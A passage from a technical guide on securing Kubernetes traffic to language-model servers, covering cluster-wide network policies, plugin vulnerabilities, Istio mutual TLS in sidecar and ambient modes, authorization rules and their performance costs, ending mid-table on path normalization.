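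A plugin that supports ClusterNetworkPolicy first checks the Admin tier, where each rule has one of three actions. Deny blocks the traffic, Accept permits it, and either one ends the evaluation. Pass leaves the decision to the ordinary network policies, which also apply when no Admin rule matches. The Baseline tier covers traffic that no ordinary policy governs. A rule in either tier affects only the traffic it matches. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-2091*, the original design document, selecting a pod with one of these policies does not isolate it the way an ordinary policy would.

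The company could use an Admin rule to protect its model servers from later mistakes in "inference":

```yaml
apiVersion: policy.networking.k8s.io/v1alpha2
kind: ClusterNetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: protect-model-servers
spec:
  tier: Admin
  priority: 10
  subject:
    pods:
      namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: inference}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {role: model-server}
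  ingress:
  - name: deny-other-namespaces
    action: Deny
    from:
    - namespaces:
        matchExpressions:
        - key: kubernetes.io/metadata.name
          operator: NotIn
          values: [inference]
```

If a developer now accidentally allows all ingress in "inference", other pods in that namespace can reach the model servers, but the gateway and dashboard still can't. But an Admin-tier Accept rule that matches too much traffic opens the model servers no matter how strict the ordinary policies are.

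The example uses a single Deny rule because cloud providers describe different orders of evaluation. In Google Cloud's *Configure cluster network policies*, rules are checked from the lowest priority number up and the first match applies, so an administrator can accept one caller and then deny all others. AWS describes Deny rules as coming before Allow rules within the tier, so the later denial would also block the accepted caller.

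The providers also disagree about traffic that no policy matches. Google's documentation says that its Kubernetes service, GKE, permits it. AWS lists "default deny" as the last step, although the same page says that pods have no restrictions by default. The company avoids this question by using its own default-deny policies.

The standard is still in alpha. Seetharaman (2026), in *[ANNOUNCE] Network Policy API v0.2.0 released*, announced the first release with ClusterNetworkPolicy in June 2026 and said that Calico, Kube-OVN and a reference implementation supported it. The developers aimed for a beta version around the KubeCon conference in November. Cilium added support in July, and Mitchell (2026), in *Google adds cluster-wide network policy to GKE preview*, reports that Google did the same in August. Implementations still differ. The June release cut the maximum number of rules in a policy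 from 100 to 25, while Google's documentation gives 100. AWS has a resource of the same name under its own API group, so a company can't move its policies to or from AWS unchanged.

### What Cilium and Calico add

Both plugins have their own policy types that go beyond the standard ones. Cilium's can include rules about HTTP requests. ADMIN Magazine's *Kubernetes networking in the kernel* gives an example in which pods in one namespace may call an application's API, while pods in another may read only its documentation page. The hypothetical company could use the same feature to let the router call only `/v1/chat/completions` on the model server. A similar rule could restrict an endpoint picker to vLLM's metrics.

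Calico has a similar feature, which is off by default and had a serious flaw until recently. *L7 policy bypass via unnormalized HTTP path matching* (2026), an advisory from Calico's developer, Tigera, explains that the plugin compared request paths with its rules without first converting the paths to a standard form. An attacker could write a forbidden path in a form that Calico treated as permitted, and the program behind it would then serve the forbidden page. A company that relied on such a rule to block `/update_weights` might have had no protection.

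Cilium's monitoring tool, Hubble, records the plugin's verdicts. Vibert and Chaiehloudj describe an audit mode in which Cilium permits traffic but logs what a policy would have blocked. Since version 1.20, the log also includes the name of the policy responsible. GKE can log every connection that a policy permits or denies, according to Google Cloud.

| Gap in standard policies | What closes it |
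|---|---|
| No explicit denial | ClusterNetworkPolicy; Cilium's own policies |
| No default for all namespaces | ClusterNetworkPolicy, Baseline tier |
| No logging | Hubble with Cilium; policy logging on GKE |
| No rules about HTTP paths | Cilium; Calico's optional feature; a service mesh |
| No encryption or certificates | A service mesh; Cilium's built-in mutual TLS, still in beta |
| Traffic from the pod's own node | Not ClusterNetworkPolicy, whose ingress rules match only pods and namespaces |
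| ICMP | Not ClusterNetworkPolicy on GKE, whose rules match only TCP, UDP and SCTP |
| Open connections after a change | Depends on the plugin |

### When the plugin itself fails

Several flaws in 2026 caused Cilium to permit traffic that it should have blocked. One of them, CVE-2026-33726, kept Cilium from enforcing ingress policies on some traffic that passed through its HTTP proxy to a pod on the same node. The flaw appeared only with certain routing settings, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-33726* (2026) notes that Cilium turns on one of them automatically in some installations on Amazon, Azure, Alibaba and Google clouds. Versions 1.17.14, 1.18.8 and 1.19.2 contain the fixes, according to *CVE-2026-33726 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

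The advisories for that flaw mention only ingress policies, so an egress rule on the caller might still have blocked the connection. This is a reason to write rules for both ends of a connection, even though the same plugin enforces them.

Docker's *CVE-2026-56743* describes a mistake in how Cilium handled address-range rules. If the administrator had given the cluster a custom name, a rule meant to admit only certain addresses also admitted other pods in the same namespace. The policy was correct, so nobody could have found the problem by reading it.

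CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-26963* (2026) reports a third Cilium flaw, in which versions 1.18.0 to 1.18.5 wrongly permitted traffic from pods on other nodes when the administrator combined certain routing and encryption settings. The Go programming language's vulnerability database specifies that Cilium might not enforce its host firewall, the rules that protect the node itself rather than its pods.

Calico lets administrators sort network policies into tiers and decide who may change each tier. Tigera's *Calico Tier Authorization Bypass via DeleteCollection* (2026) explains that Calico didn't check these tier permissions for bulk deletions, so a user with permission to delete policies in bulk could remove policies from tiers they weren't allowed to change. Tigera rated the flaw as medium severity, and an attacker needed considerable permissions to exploit it.

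### Misconfigurations in published applications

Bufalino and colleagues offer the best evidence on how often applications come without working network policies. They studied 287 open-source applications from six organizations, each packaged as a Helm chart (a ready-made set of Kubernetes configuration files). They installed each application in an empty cluster and compared the ports it declared with the ports it opened. They assumed an attacker who controls one container but has no special permissions, much like one who has just broken into the hypothetical company's gateway.

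They found 634 misconfigurations, and 259 of the applications (90%) had at least one.

| Misconfiguration | Number found |
|---|---|
| No network policy, or one that is off by default | 241 |
| Open port that the configuration doesn't declare | 188 |
| Declared port that isn't open | 67 |
| Labels shared by unrelated components or services | 57 |
| Ports that change at every start | 35 |
| Services with wrong port references | 35 |
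| Use of the node's own network | 11 |

Attackers can get in through ports that a program opens but does not declare. Concourse, a tool for building and testing software, opened control channels to its worker machines that were meant only for its own use, but any pod in the cluster could reach them. The researchers used these channels to run containers of their choice on the workers. Shared labels are also a risk because network policies select pods by label, so a rule written for one program may also apply to another. The developers who responded to the researchers considered shared labels the most serious of the problems.

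Bufalino and colleagues also tested whether network policies helped. Of the charts, 101 contained policies, and the researchers turned on any that were off. Misconfigured ports remained reachable in 18 of those charts, on 67 pods in all. Some of the ports changed at every start, and some policies applied to pods on the node's own network, where they had no effect. The researchers conclude that policies failed to fix the misconfigurations in most cases. That seems inconsistent with 18 charts out of 101, unless few of the others had misconfigured ports.

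These figures describe what organizations publish, not how companies run their clusters. Several maintainers told the researchers that users should write their own policies because every cluster is different, but the study can't show how many users do. Misconfigurations were much less common in charts that organizations had written for their own use, affecting 18 of 46, compared with 241 of the other 244 in the published table. (The table's rows add up to 290 charts rather than 287.) Wikimedia, for example, generates its network policies automatically from the ports that each application declares.

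Common checking tools would have missed most of the problems. Only four of the 11 tools compared flagged missing network policies, and none found every type of misconfiguration. The widely used CIS Kubernetes Benchmark contains 30 recommendations about the API server but only two about network policies: the network plugin should support them, and every namespace should have some. A namespace with a single policy that permits all traffic would meet the second.

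### Testing that a policy is in force

The only reliable way to test a network policy is to attempt connections that it should block. The Kubernetes developers' test suite creates nine pods in three namespaces and has each pod call all nine, for 81 results. It first does this without policies to confirm that every call succeeds, because a call can also fail when the server is down. After each policy change, it repeats the calls and compares the results with what the policies should permit.

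This method exposed a bug in the OVN-Kubernetes plugin, which kept blocking traffic after the testers had deleted every policy. Cyclonus, a more thorough tool, generates its own policies and ran 112 test cases in a published example. Its developers found problems in almost every plugin they had tested by 2021. Both tools check the plugin, so a company must still test its own policies.

The hypothetical company can start with a small version of the test. One gateway, one chat application, one router, one model server and the dashboard make 20 possible pairs of caller and receiver. Once the company deletes the dashboard's stray egress policy, three calls should succeed (gateway to application, application to router, router to model server) and the other 17 should fail. The test should also try other ports on the model server, which should be closed even to the router.

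CVE-2026-33726 affected only traffic within one node, so the company should test calls from the model server's own node as well as from other nodes. Amazon's plugin does not enforce egress rules on a test pod that someone starts by hand, so the test pods should belong to a Deployment. The company should repeat the test after each upgrade of the plugin, and could also attempt a forbidden call every few minutes and raise an alarm if one succeeds.

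## Mutual TLS and workload identity

A network policy identifies a caller only by its pod's labels and network address. Cilium, for instance, assigns one number to all pods with identical labels and looks up that number from the source address of each new connection (Mostafaei and Van Liempd, *Meshlib*, 2026). The caller never has to prove its identity, so if a flaw in the plugin skips the check or someone forges the router's address, the model server has no other way to detect that the caller isn't the router. Network policies also leave traffic unencrypted, so anyone who can tap the link between two nodes can read customers' questions and the model's answers.

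Mutual TLS requires a caller to prove that it holds a private key. Each program gets a pair of keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that it gives out. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the private key but can't produce one. A certificate authority that both sides trust signs a certificate linking the public key to a name.

A company can add all this without changing its programs by using a service mesh, which routes their traffic through proxies that handle the keys and encryption. Istio, a widely used open-source mesh, has a control plane called istiod that configures the proxies and serves as the certificate authority.

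### How a pod gets its certificate

The name in an Istio certificate is a SPIFFE ID, a name that follows the SPIFFE standard for identifying programs. Istio builds it from the pod's namespace and service account, as in `spiffe://cluster.local/ns/default/sa/my-sa`, an example from training material by Big Bang, a US Defense Department software platform. If the hypothetical company runs its router in the `inference` namespace under a service account called `router`, the router's identity is `spiffe://cluster.local/ns/inference/sa/router`. The first part, `cluster.local`, is the trust domain, the group of identities that one authority vouches for.

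Istio's *Security* and Istio's *Security Model* describe how a pod gets its certificate in sidecar mode, the design in which every pod has its own proxy:

1. The router's pod starts, and Kubernetes gives it a service account token, a signed statement of which account the pod runs under.
2. An Istio agent inside the pod creates a private key and writes a signing request, which contains the public key and the SPIFFE ID it wants.
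3. The agent sends the request and the token to istiod. The private key stays in the pod.
4. istiod asks the Kubernetes API server whether the token is genuine and meant for Istio's certificate authority. It also checks that the requested identity matches the account in the token.
5. istiod signs the certificate. The agent passes it, with the private key, to the pod's proxy, a program called Envoy.
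6. The agent repeats the process before the certificate expires.

Step 4 prevents impersonation. If the old test dashboard requested the router's identity, istiod would reject the request because the dashboard's token is for a different account.

According to the personal blog youngju.dev, certificates last 24 hours by default and the agent renews them at about the halfway point. Running pods can therefore survive an istiod outage of up to about 12 hours. Shortening the lifetime to one hour limits how long a stolen key can be used, but leaves only about half an hour to repair istiod.

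The identity belongs to the service account, not the pod, so the company's two model-server pods share an identity. Kubernetes puts a pod under its namespace's `default` account unless the configuration names another. If the company forgot to name accounts in "inference", the router and the model servers would have the same SPIFFE ID, and no mesh rule based on identity could distinguish them. Each program therefore needs its own account. Even then, anyone with permission to create pods in "inference" can start one under the router's account and receive a genuine router certificate, much as they could give a pod the router's label.

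The network policies from the previous section would also break step 3. They deny all egress from "inference" except to the model servers and DNS, so the agent can't reach istiod until the company adds a rule for that connection.

### The handshake between router and model server

When the router calls a model server in sidecar mode, it opens an ordinary unencrypted connection. Redirection rules inside its pod send the connection to the pod's own proxy, which contacts the proxy in the model server's pod. The two proxies then perform the TLS handshake. Rahul, Hanawal and colleagues (2026), in *PQC Migration*, outline the message flow in TLS 1.3, the current version. With a client certificate, it goes like this:

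1. The router's proxy sends a list of the methods it supports and a fresh public key, which it created for this connection only.
2. The model server's proxy replies with a fresh public key of its own. Each side combines its own fresh private key with the other's public one, and both arrive at the same secret. They encrypt everything after this point.
3. The model server's proxy asks for the router's certificate. It also sends its own certificate and a signature over all the messages so far.
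4. The router's proxy checks that the mesh's authority signed the certificate, that the signature matches the public key in it, and that the named identity may run the model service.
5. The router's proxy sends its certificate and its own signature over the messages.
6. The model server's proxy makes the same cryptographic checks and confirms that the caller belongs to its trust domain. It now has a verified name for the caller, which access rules can use.

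Both sides also exchange a final message that reveals any tampering with the earlier ones. Ordinary TLS, as on a public website, normally omits the client certificate request and step 5, so the visitor stays anonymous.

A certificate isn't secret, and copying one doesn't help an attacker because only the holder of the private key can produce the signature in step 5. A signature recorded from an earlier handshake fails because it covers that handshake's keys, and each handshake generates new ones.

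The name check in step 4 protects the router from a false model server. Suppose an attacker has a valid certificate for the test dashboard and diverts the router's calls to their own server to collect prompts. The router's proxy ends the connection because the dashboard's identity isn't on the list for the model service. The check covers chat requests because they use HTTP. Istio warns that it doesn't protect other traffic from DNS spoofing, in which an attacker supplies a false address for a service. For that traffic, the proxy can identify the intended service only by its address.

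The receiving proxy decrypts the request and passes it to vLLM over a local connection, so vLLM needs no certificate and no changes. But the decrypted request is readable inside the pod and by anyone who controls the node.

### Sidecar mode and ambient mode

Istio's newer design, ambient mode, takes the proxy out of the pod. Each node runs one shared proxy called ztunnel, which handles connections for all the mesh's pods on that node. Ztunnel works on whole TCP connections and doesn't read the HTTP requests inside them, so rules about paths such as `/update_weights` require an additional proxy called a waypoint.

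Traffic still has to leave the pod through ztunnel. Istio's *Ztunnel traffic redirection* explains that an agent on the node enters the pod's network namespace (the Linux kernel's private set of network interfaces for that pod, not a Kubernetes namespace) and installs redirection rules there. ztunnel, which runs outside the pod, then opens three ports in that network namespace: 15001 for outgoing traffic, 15008 for encrypted incoming traffic and 15006 for unencrypted incoming traffic. Between nodes, the original connection travels inside an encrypted tunnel that Istio calls HBONE.

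ztunnel holds one certificate for each service account that has a pod on its node. Istio's *Ambient data plane* describes how it gets them: ztunnel proves its own identity to the certificate authority but requests a certificate in the name of, say, the router. The authority must refuse if no pod with that identity runs on the node. ztunnel never uses its own identity for connections between workloads.

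| | Sidecar mode | Ambient mode |
|---|---|---|
| Where the private key is | In the pod | In ztunnel, outside the pod |
| Where interception happens | Inside the pod, by the pod's own proxy | Inside the pod's network namespace, by the node's ztunnel |
| Which server identity the caller accepts | Any identity that belongs to a pod behind the service | The identity expected of that particular pod |
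| What HTTP rules need | The same proxy | A separate waypoint |
| Adding a pod to the mesh | The pod has to restart | The pod can keep running |

The third row matters when one service has pods under several accounts. If production and experimental model servers shared a service name, a caller in sidecar mode would accept an experimental server's certificate from a production address, while a caller in ambient mode would reject it. The company's model servers share an account, so the stricter check doesn't benefit the company.

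The last row matters more for model servers than for most programs, because restarting a model server to add a sidecar means reloading half a terabyte of weights into its accelerators.

Ambient mode also requires changes to the network policies. In sidecar mode, an encrypted call to vLLM still arrives on port 8000, so the policies work as written. In ambient mode, the call arrives at the pod on port 15008, and a policy that permits only port 8000 blocks it. The company has to permit 15008 in both the router's and the model servers' policies, and should then remove 8000 so that the network plugin also blocks unencrypted calls. The plugin can no longer detect the destination port inside the tunnel, so the mesh's authorization rules have to restrict the router to port 8000.

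Linkerd, another open-source mesh, resembles Istio's sidecar mode but uses its own small proxy instead of Envoy. It uses mutual TLS by default for TCP traffic between pods in the mesh, but it also accepts callers without certificates unless an administrator changes a setting.

Cilium's approach differs more. In the configuration that Bremler Barr, Lavi and colleagues (2024) tested in *Technical Report*, it encrypted traffic between nodes with WireGuard or IPsec, which protect links between machines rather than connections between programs. By design, it left traffic between pods on the same node unencrypted. A wiretap between nodes wouldn't capture that traffic, because it never leaves the node. But calls within a node weren't authenticated either, and a compromised pod may well share a node with its target.

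### Permissive and strict mode

Installing Istio doesn't by itself block anyone from calling the model server. Istio's proxies automatically use mutual TLS with each other, but its *Security Best Practices* notes that by default they also accept plaintext (unencrypted traffic) from anyone else. This default, called permissive mode, lets companies move programs into the mesh one at a time. The test dashboard, which has no proxy and no certificate, can call the model server in plaintext, and the model server's proxy passes the request on. Istio's *Mutual TLS Migration* warns that in this mode, plaintext traffic gets no authentication or authorization checks by default.

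Working network policies would block the dashboard's call first. The mesh is supposed to help when those policies fail, as they did in Cilium's CVE-2026-33726, but in permissive mode it would let through the same call that the plugin failed to block.

Strict mode refuses plaintext. This policy turns it on for every pod in "inference":

```yaml
apiVersion: security.istio.io/v1
kind: PeerAuthentication
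metadata:
  name: default
  namespace: inference
spec:
  mtls:
    mode: STRICT
```

The same policy in Istio's own namespace, usually `istio-system`, covers the whole mesh. A policy for particular pods overrides one for their namespace, which overrides one for the mesh. If two policies select the same pods, Istio uses the older one. If an engineer set the model servers to permissive during the migration and forgot about it, that old policy would override a new strict policy for the namespace, and even a new strict policy for the model servers themselves. In ambient mode, the company can also block plaintext with an authorization policy that requires an identity, because a caller from outside the mesh has none.

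Istio can exempt single ports from strict mutual TLS. youngju.dev (2026) gives the example of port 9090, left permissive so that Prometheus, a monitoring program outside the mesh, can collect metrics. This would be a serious mistake on a vLLM server, which publishes its metrics on the same port as its other endpoints. An exception on port 8000 would also admit plaintext calls to `/update_weights` from any pod that can reach the port. The company should bring Prometheus into the mesh instead.

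Strict mode immediately cuts off every legitimate caller without a proxy, such as an old virtual machine or a scheduled job, so the company needs to find these callers first. Istio's request counter, `istio_requests_total`, has a `connection_security_policy` label, which is `mutual_tls` for encrypted requests and `none` for plaintext. youngju.dev recommends listing every source of plaintext requests and dealing with each before the switch, one namespace at a time. Istio also suggests a Grafana dashboard that shows which workloads still send plaintext.

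A week of these counts can miss a job that runs once a month. The counter also covers only HTTP requests, while ztunnel reports TCP metrics, so a company that uses ambient mode without waypoints has to look at connections instead.

After the switch, the company should call the model server in plaintext from a pod outside the mesh and confirm that the call fails. Istio's migration guide uses a namespace called `legacy` for this test. But in the example cluster, the network policies would block the call before it reached the mesh, so the test would pass even in permissive mode. The company needs to run the test in a test cluster without those policies, or add a temporary rule that lets the test pod through.

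### Compromised pods and stolen keys

In strict mode, someone who taps the link between the router's node and a model server's node records only encrypted data. A pod that forges the router's address fails the handshake because it can't produce the router's signature.

The handshake doesn't determine what a caller may do, however. Every pod in the mesh has a valid certificate, including the gateway, so an attacker who has taken over the gateway can complete the handshake with a model server under the gateway's name, even in strict mode. According to Istio, mutual TLS provides authentication but not authorization, so anyone with a valid certificate can still use a service. Refusing the gateway's calls requires an authorization policy, a mesh rule that specifies which identities may make which calls.

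In both modes, an attacker who runs code inside a pod acts under that pod's identity. If they take over the router, their requests to the model server go through the usual proxy with the usual certificate, and no check on the connection can distinguish them from real customers' requests.

In sidecar mode, the attacker can also steal the private key that proves the router's identity. The proxy runs in the same pod as the application with no real barrier between them, so a compromised application can extract the key, according to Istio. The attacker can then impersonate the router from another machine, even after the company has noticed the break-in and deleted the pod.

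The 24-hour lifetime should limit this, but an attacker may be able to extend their access. The pod may also contain the service account token, which the attacker can use to request new certificates. Kubernetes rejects the usual kind of token once its pod is deleted. But Istio's certificate authority by default also accepts an existing certificate as proof of identity, so an attacker who can still reach istiod could try to renew the stolen certificate before it expires.

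A stolen router key is most useful to someone who can also open a connection to a model server. The network policies admit only pods with the router's labels, so the network plugin blocks a thief who tries the key from the test dashboard, even though the key provides a valid identity. The TLS handshake in turn stops an attacker who forges an address but has no valid key. The best argument for using both controls is that each stops attacks that get past the other. The stolen key also can't decrypt traffic recorded earlier, because each TLS 1.3 connection between the proxies gets its secret from fresh keys. It doesn't give access to the object store either, which requires a separate credential.

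An attacker who steals the model server's own key and can also divert the router's calls could pose as the server and read every prompt.

In ambient mode, the pod contains neither the key nor a token for requesting a certificate. An attacker inside the router can misuse its identity only while they control the pod, so deleting the pod ends the misuse. Ztunnel holds the keys instead, so anyone who compromises it gets the identities of all mesh pods on its node. This seems a good tradeoff for a router that handles untrusted text, because attackers can reach the router's code far more easily than ztunnel's.

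Istio guarantees only that a compromised pod can't bypass another pod's proxy, so the pod may still bypass its own. A compromised router can therefore ignore its own sidecar's limits on outbound connections, but it still has to pass the checks at the model server. A compromised model server can accept calls that its own sidecar would have refused.

### What the mesh costs in time and processor use

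In 2024, Bremler Barr and colleagues compared four service meshes with mutual TLS enabled. They ran a load generator and a simple web server in a Kubernetes cluster on Google Cloud machines with eight virtual processors each. The server waited 200 milliseconds before each response to imitate real work. Each test sent requests at a constant rate for five minutes.

Adding mutual TLS directly to the programs, without a mesh, raised the 99th-percentile latency (the time within which 99% of requests finish) by at most 3%, but raised processor and memory use by as much as 100%. The meshes added far more overhead. The table shows what each added at 3,200 requests per second over 1,600 connections, with caller and server on different nodes. Without a mesh, the 99th-percentile latency was 220 milliseconds.

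| Mesh | Added latency, 99th percentile | Added processor cores (caller / server) |
|---|---|---|
| Istio, sidecar mode | 370 ms | 0.74 / 0.74 |
| Istio, ambient mode | 30 ms | 0.23 / 0.24 |
| Linkerd | 80 ms | 0.22 / 0.15 |
| Cilium | 220 ms | 0.10 / 0.03 |

HTTP parsing limited the sidecar's throughput far more than encryption did. When the researchers pushed Istio to its maximum throughput, turning off mutual TLS made almost no difference, but also turning off HTTP parsing raised throughput nearly fivefold. The sidecars read every request in full, which ztunnel doesn't do, so part of the difference in the table reflects this extra work. In 2026, Mostafaei and Van Liempd found the same pattern in Cilium. Sending requests through its HTTP proxy roughly tripled latency and processor use compared with checking only connections, and parsing accounted for 62% to 77% of the added latency.

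A test at a lighter load measured much smaller delays. *MANATEE* (2026), a paper about software for mobile networks, compared Istio 1.28 in both modes, Cilium 1.18 and no mesh on a three-node cluster, with up to 1,000 small messages per second. Sidecars made messages 60% to 75% slower than no mesh, but the added time stayed well below one millisecond. The meshes handled the messages as plain TCP, so the sidecars had no HTTP to parse. Cilium was faster than no mesh, which the paper attributes to Cilium handling packets inside the kernel.

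Istio's *Performance and Scalability* reports that at 1,000 requests per second, version 1.24 uses about 0.20 virtual processors for a sidecar, 0.25 for a waypoint and 0.06 for a ztunnel. Microsoft's *Istio service mesh add-on performance* reports roughly 0.4 for a sidecar on its cloud, at the same rate with 16 connections.

The newest comparison is *Benchmarking gRPC Load Balancing on Kubernetes in 2026* (2026) by Buoyant, which makes Linkerd and so has an interest in the result. Buoyant tested five copies of a small server on Amazon's cloud, with every mesh's HTTP-level proxies turned on.

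| Setup | Median latency | 99th percentile | Proxy cores per 1,000 requests/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mesh | 3.4 ms | 57.2 ms | None |
| Linkerd 2.20 | 11.2 ms | 25.3 ms | 0.22 |
| Istio 1.30, ambient with waypoint | 22.8 ms | 30.6 ms | 0.12, without ztunnel |
| Istio 1.30, sidecar | 28.5 ms | 41.6 ms | 0.28 |
| Cilium 1.19.4, HTTP proxy | 28.8 ms | 44.7 ms | Not reported |

These latencies reflect capacity more than delay under normal load. Buoyant kept 200 requests in progress at all times, so the Istio sidecar setup, which completed 6,758 requests per second, had to average about 30 milliseconds per request (200 ÷ 6,758). The high 99th percentile without a mesh instead came from Kubernetes sending the test's single connection to one of the five servers, which then had to handle every request.

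A language model has to process the whole prompt before it produces the first token of its answer. Suppose this takes the company's model 500 milliseconds. The request crosses three internal connections between the gateway and the model server. If sidecars added 1 millisecond to each, which is more than in the *MANATEE* test, the total would be 3 milliseconds, or 0.6% of the wait, which customers wouldn't notice.

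If each connection added 370 milliseconds, as in the 2024 test, three connections would add 1.1 seconds, which customers would notice. But one copy of a very large model is unlikely to receive 3,200 requests per second. At 10 requests per second, a sidecar would use about 0.002 virtual processors, based on Istio's figures.

Answers are harder to estimate because a chat service usually sends them token by token. Ten 500-token answers per second could mean 5,000 small messages per second through the proxies, five times the highest rate in the *MANATEE* test. The company should measure this with its own traffic before choosing a mode. If the sidecars are slow, the 2024 results suggest turning off HTTP parsing where no rule needs it and leaving encryption on.

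Future quantum computers could decrypt traffic recorded today, but TLS 1.3 can already combine its usual key exchange with a quantum-resistant one. Rahul and colleagues found that this adds only about 2 milliseconds to each new mutual TLS connection. Quantum-resistant certificates are harder to introduce, according to *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026), partly because a single signature can be 3,309 bytes instead of 64.

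## Authorization rules in a service mesh

Mutual TLS lets a model server's proxy verify each caller's identity, and authorization policies specify which calls that caller may make. istiod distributes these policies, and the receiving proxy enforces them.

### The order of evaluation

An authorization policy covers the pods in its own namespace, or only those with certain labels, and one in `istio-system` can cover the whole mesh. According to Istio's *Authorization Policy*, the proxy evaluates each request in this order:

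1. If a CUSTOM policy matches, the proxy consults an external program, for example one that looks up a customer's remaining quota. If the program refuses the request, so does the proxy.
2. If any DENY policy matches, the proxy refuses the request.
3. If the pod has no ALLOW policies, the proxy accepts the request.
4. If any ALLOW policy matches, the proxy accepts the request.
5. Otherwise, the proxy refuses it.

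Because of step 3, a pod without policies accepts requests from everyone. Once the company adds one ALLOW policy, the pod accepts only what its ALLOW policies list. If someone later deletes that policy, step 3 applies again and every pod in the mesh can call the model server.

Istio recommends a default-deny pattern to prevent this. The company adds an ALLOW policy that has no rules:

```yaml
apiVersion: security.istio.io/v1
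kind: AuthorizationPolicy
metadata:
  name: allow-nothing
  namespace: inference
spec: {}
```

This policy never matches a request, but while it exists, step 3 can't apply. If the company forgets to permit a legitimate call, the call fails and somebody complains. Without the default denial, a forgotten restriction would leave the model server open, and probably nobody would notice.

ALLOW policies are additive, like standard network policies, so a developer who adds one that permits everything cancels the default denial. The mesh also supports DENY policies, which standard network policies don't. The company can put one in `istio-system`, where its developers can't edit it, to refuse any caller of the model servers whose identity isn't on a short list. The proxy checks this policy before any ALLOW policy, so the developer's mistake doesn't admit anyone who isn't on the list.

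### Rules for the model server

A rule can specify who is calling (`from`), what they are asking for (`to`) and further conditions (`when`). A request must satisfy every part that the rule contains. This policy covers the model servers in sidecar mode:

```yaml
metadata:
  name: model-server
  namespace: inference
spec:
  selector:
    matchLabels: {role: model-server}
  action: ALLOW
  rules:
  - from:
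    - source:
        principals: ["cluster.local/ns/inference/sa/router"]
    to:
    - operation:
        methods: ["POST"]
        paths: ["/v1/chat/completions"]
  - from:
    - source:
        principals: ["cluster.local/ns/inference/sa/model-operator"]
    to:
    - operation:
        methods: ["POST"]
        paths: ["/v1/load_lora_adapter", "/update_weights"]
  - from:
    - source:
        principals: ["cluster.local/ns/monitoring/sa/prometheus"]
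    to:
    - operation:
        methods: ["GET"]
        paths: ["/metrics"]
```

The `principals` are SPIFFE IDs without the `spiffe://` prefix. If the router also used vLLM's plain completion path, the company would add `/v1/completions` to the first rule. For a Triton server, the operator's rule would list the paths for loading models instead.

| Caller | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Router | `/v1/chat/completions` | Accepted |
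| Router | `/update_weights` or `/invocations` | Refused, wrong path |
| Operator | `/v1/load_lora_adapter` | Accepted |
| Operator | `/v1/chat/completions` | Refused, wrong path |
| Gateway, with a valid certificate | `/v1/chat/completions` | Refused, wrong identity |
| Test dashboard, in plaintext | Anything | Refused, no identity |

These rules fix two weaknesses of vLLM's API key, which doesn't protect `/invocations` or distinguish customers from administrators. An attacker who takes over the router can still query the model but can no longer load an adapter or replace the weights.

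The operator's pod also needs a network policy that lets it reach the model servers. The pod could run only while someone is loading an adapter, so that attackers have less time to find and compromise it.

A misplaced dash can undo the policy, as it can in a network policy. If `to` starts a new list item, the first rule becomes two separate rules. One lets the router call any path, and the other lets any caller use the chat path.

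### What the node proxy can enforce

In ambient mode, ztunnel can enforce only part of the policy above, because it doesn't read HTTP requests.

| Rule about | ztunnel | Sidecar or waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's identity or namespace | Yes | Yes |
| Caller's address, destination port | Yes | Yes |
| HTTP method, path or header | No | Yes |
| User token | No | Yes |

If the company applied the policy unchanged in ambient mode, the chat service would stop working, because ztunnel blocks more traffic than intended when a policy contains HTTP fields. Ambient Mesh's *Authorization policies with ztunnel* explains that ztunnel treats an ALLOW policy with these fields as empty, so the policy never matches. For a DENY policy, ztunnel ignores the HTTP fields and enforces the rest, so a policy that denies everyone access to `/update_weights` would block every connection.

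The company needs a waypoint for its path rules. According to Istio's *Configure waypoint proxies*, a waypoint by default handles only traffic addressed to a Kubernetes service, the shared name for a group of pods. A router that picks a particular model server may connect to that pod's own address instead, and its calls would skip the waypoint and all the path rules. To prevent this, the company can set the waypoint's `istio.io/waypoint-for` label to `workload` or `all` and assign the model-server pods to it. The same setting covers calls from Prometheus, which often connects to pod addresses too.

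The waypoint also changes which identity ztunnel sees. Istio's *Use Layer 4 security policy* points out that a waypoint connects to the destination under its own identity, not the original caller's. The company therefore moves the `model-server` policy to the waypoint by replacing `selector` with `targetRefs`, which names the waypoint. It then adds a second policy for ztunnel:

```yaml
metadata:
  name: only-through-waypoint
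  namespace: inference
spec:
  selector:
    matchLabels: {role: model-server}
  action: ALLOW
  rules:
  - from:
    - source:
        principals: ["cluster.local/ns/inference/sa/model-waypoint"]
    to:
    - operation:
        ports: ["8000"]
```

The second policy is essential because it makes ztunnel refuse any traffic that didn't come through the waypoint. Istio's *Use Layer 7 features* warns that a waypoint's policies apply only to traffic that reaches it, and callers outside the mesh connect straight to the pod.

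The network policies have to follow the new route by allowing the router to connect to the waypoint and the model servers to accept connections only from the waypoint. This makes the waypoint a valuable target. According to Istio, an attacker who takes it over can read, change or drop all the traffic it handles. The attacker could also call any path on the model servers, since ztunnel checks only the identity and port. The model servers should therefore have their own waypoint.

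Calls from an Istio ingress gateway skip waypoints by default. If the company's gateway in "edge" is an Istio ingress gateway, a path rule on a waypoint in front of the chat application won't apply to customers' requests until the company changes a label and a setting in istiod.

### Allow-lists, deny-lists and an extra slash

The proxy and the application behind it may interpret the same path differently. Istio gives the example of a policy that denies requests for `/data/secret` and an attacker who requests `/data//secret`. The proxy lets the request through because the paths don't match, but the application treats the two slashes as one and returns the secret.

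A policy that allowed only `/public` would have blocked this request, because `/data//secret` isn't `/public`. An allow-list doesn't need to cover every way of writing a forbidden path. If an unusual spelling of a permitted path doesn't match the list, a legitimate caller gets an error.

A rule's action and match type together determine whether it fails safely. Istio's `paths` field matches the listed paths, and `notPaths` matches all paths except those listed. The table shows what happens to a path in an unexpected form when each rule applies alone.

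| | `paths` | `notPaths` |
|---|---|---|
| ALLOW | Refused | Accepted |
| DENY | Accepted | Refused |

Identities work the same way. If the company left the model servers in permissive mode and wrote a DENY rule naming the test dashboard's identity, the dashboard could still call in plaintext, because the rule wouldn't match a caller with no identity. Istio's *Security Bulletins* lists a 2021 warning about misusing identity fields with plaintext traffic. The ALLOW rules above refuse the dashboard whether or not it calls in plaintext.

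Istio can also normalize paths, converting them to a standard form before comparing them with its authorization rules. It passes the converted path to the application, so the two are less likely to interpret the path differently.

| Setting | `/a/../b` | `/a//b` | `/a%2fb` |
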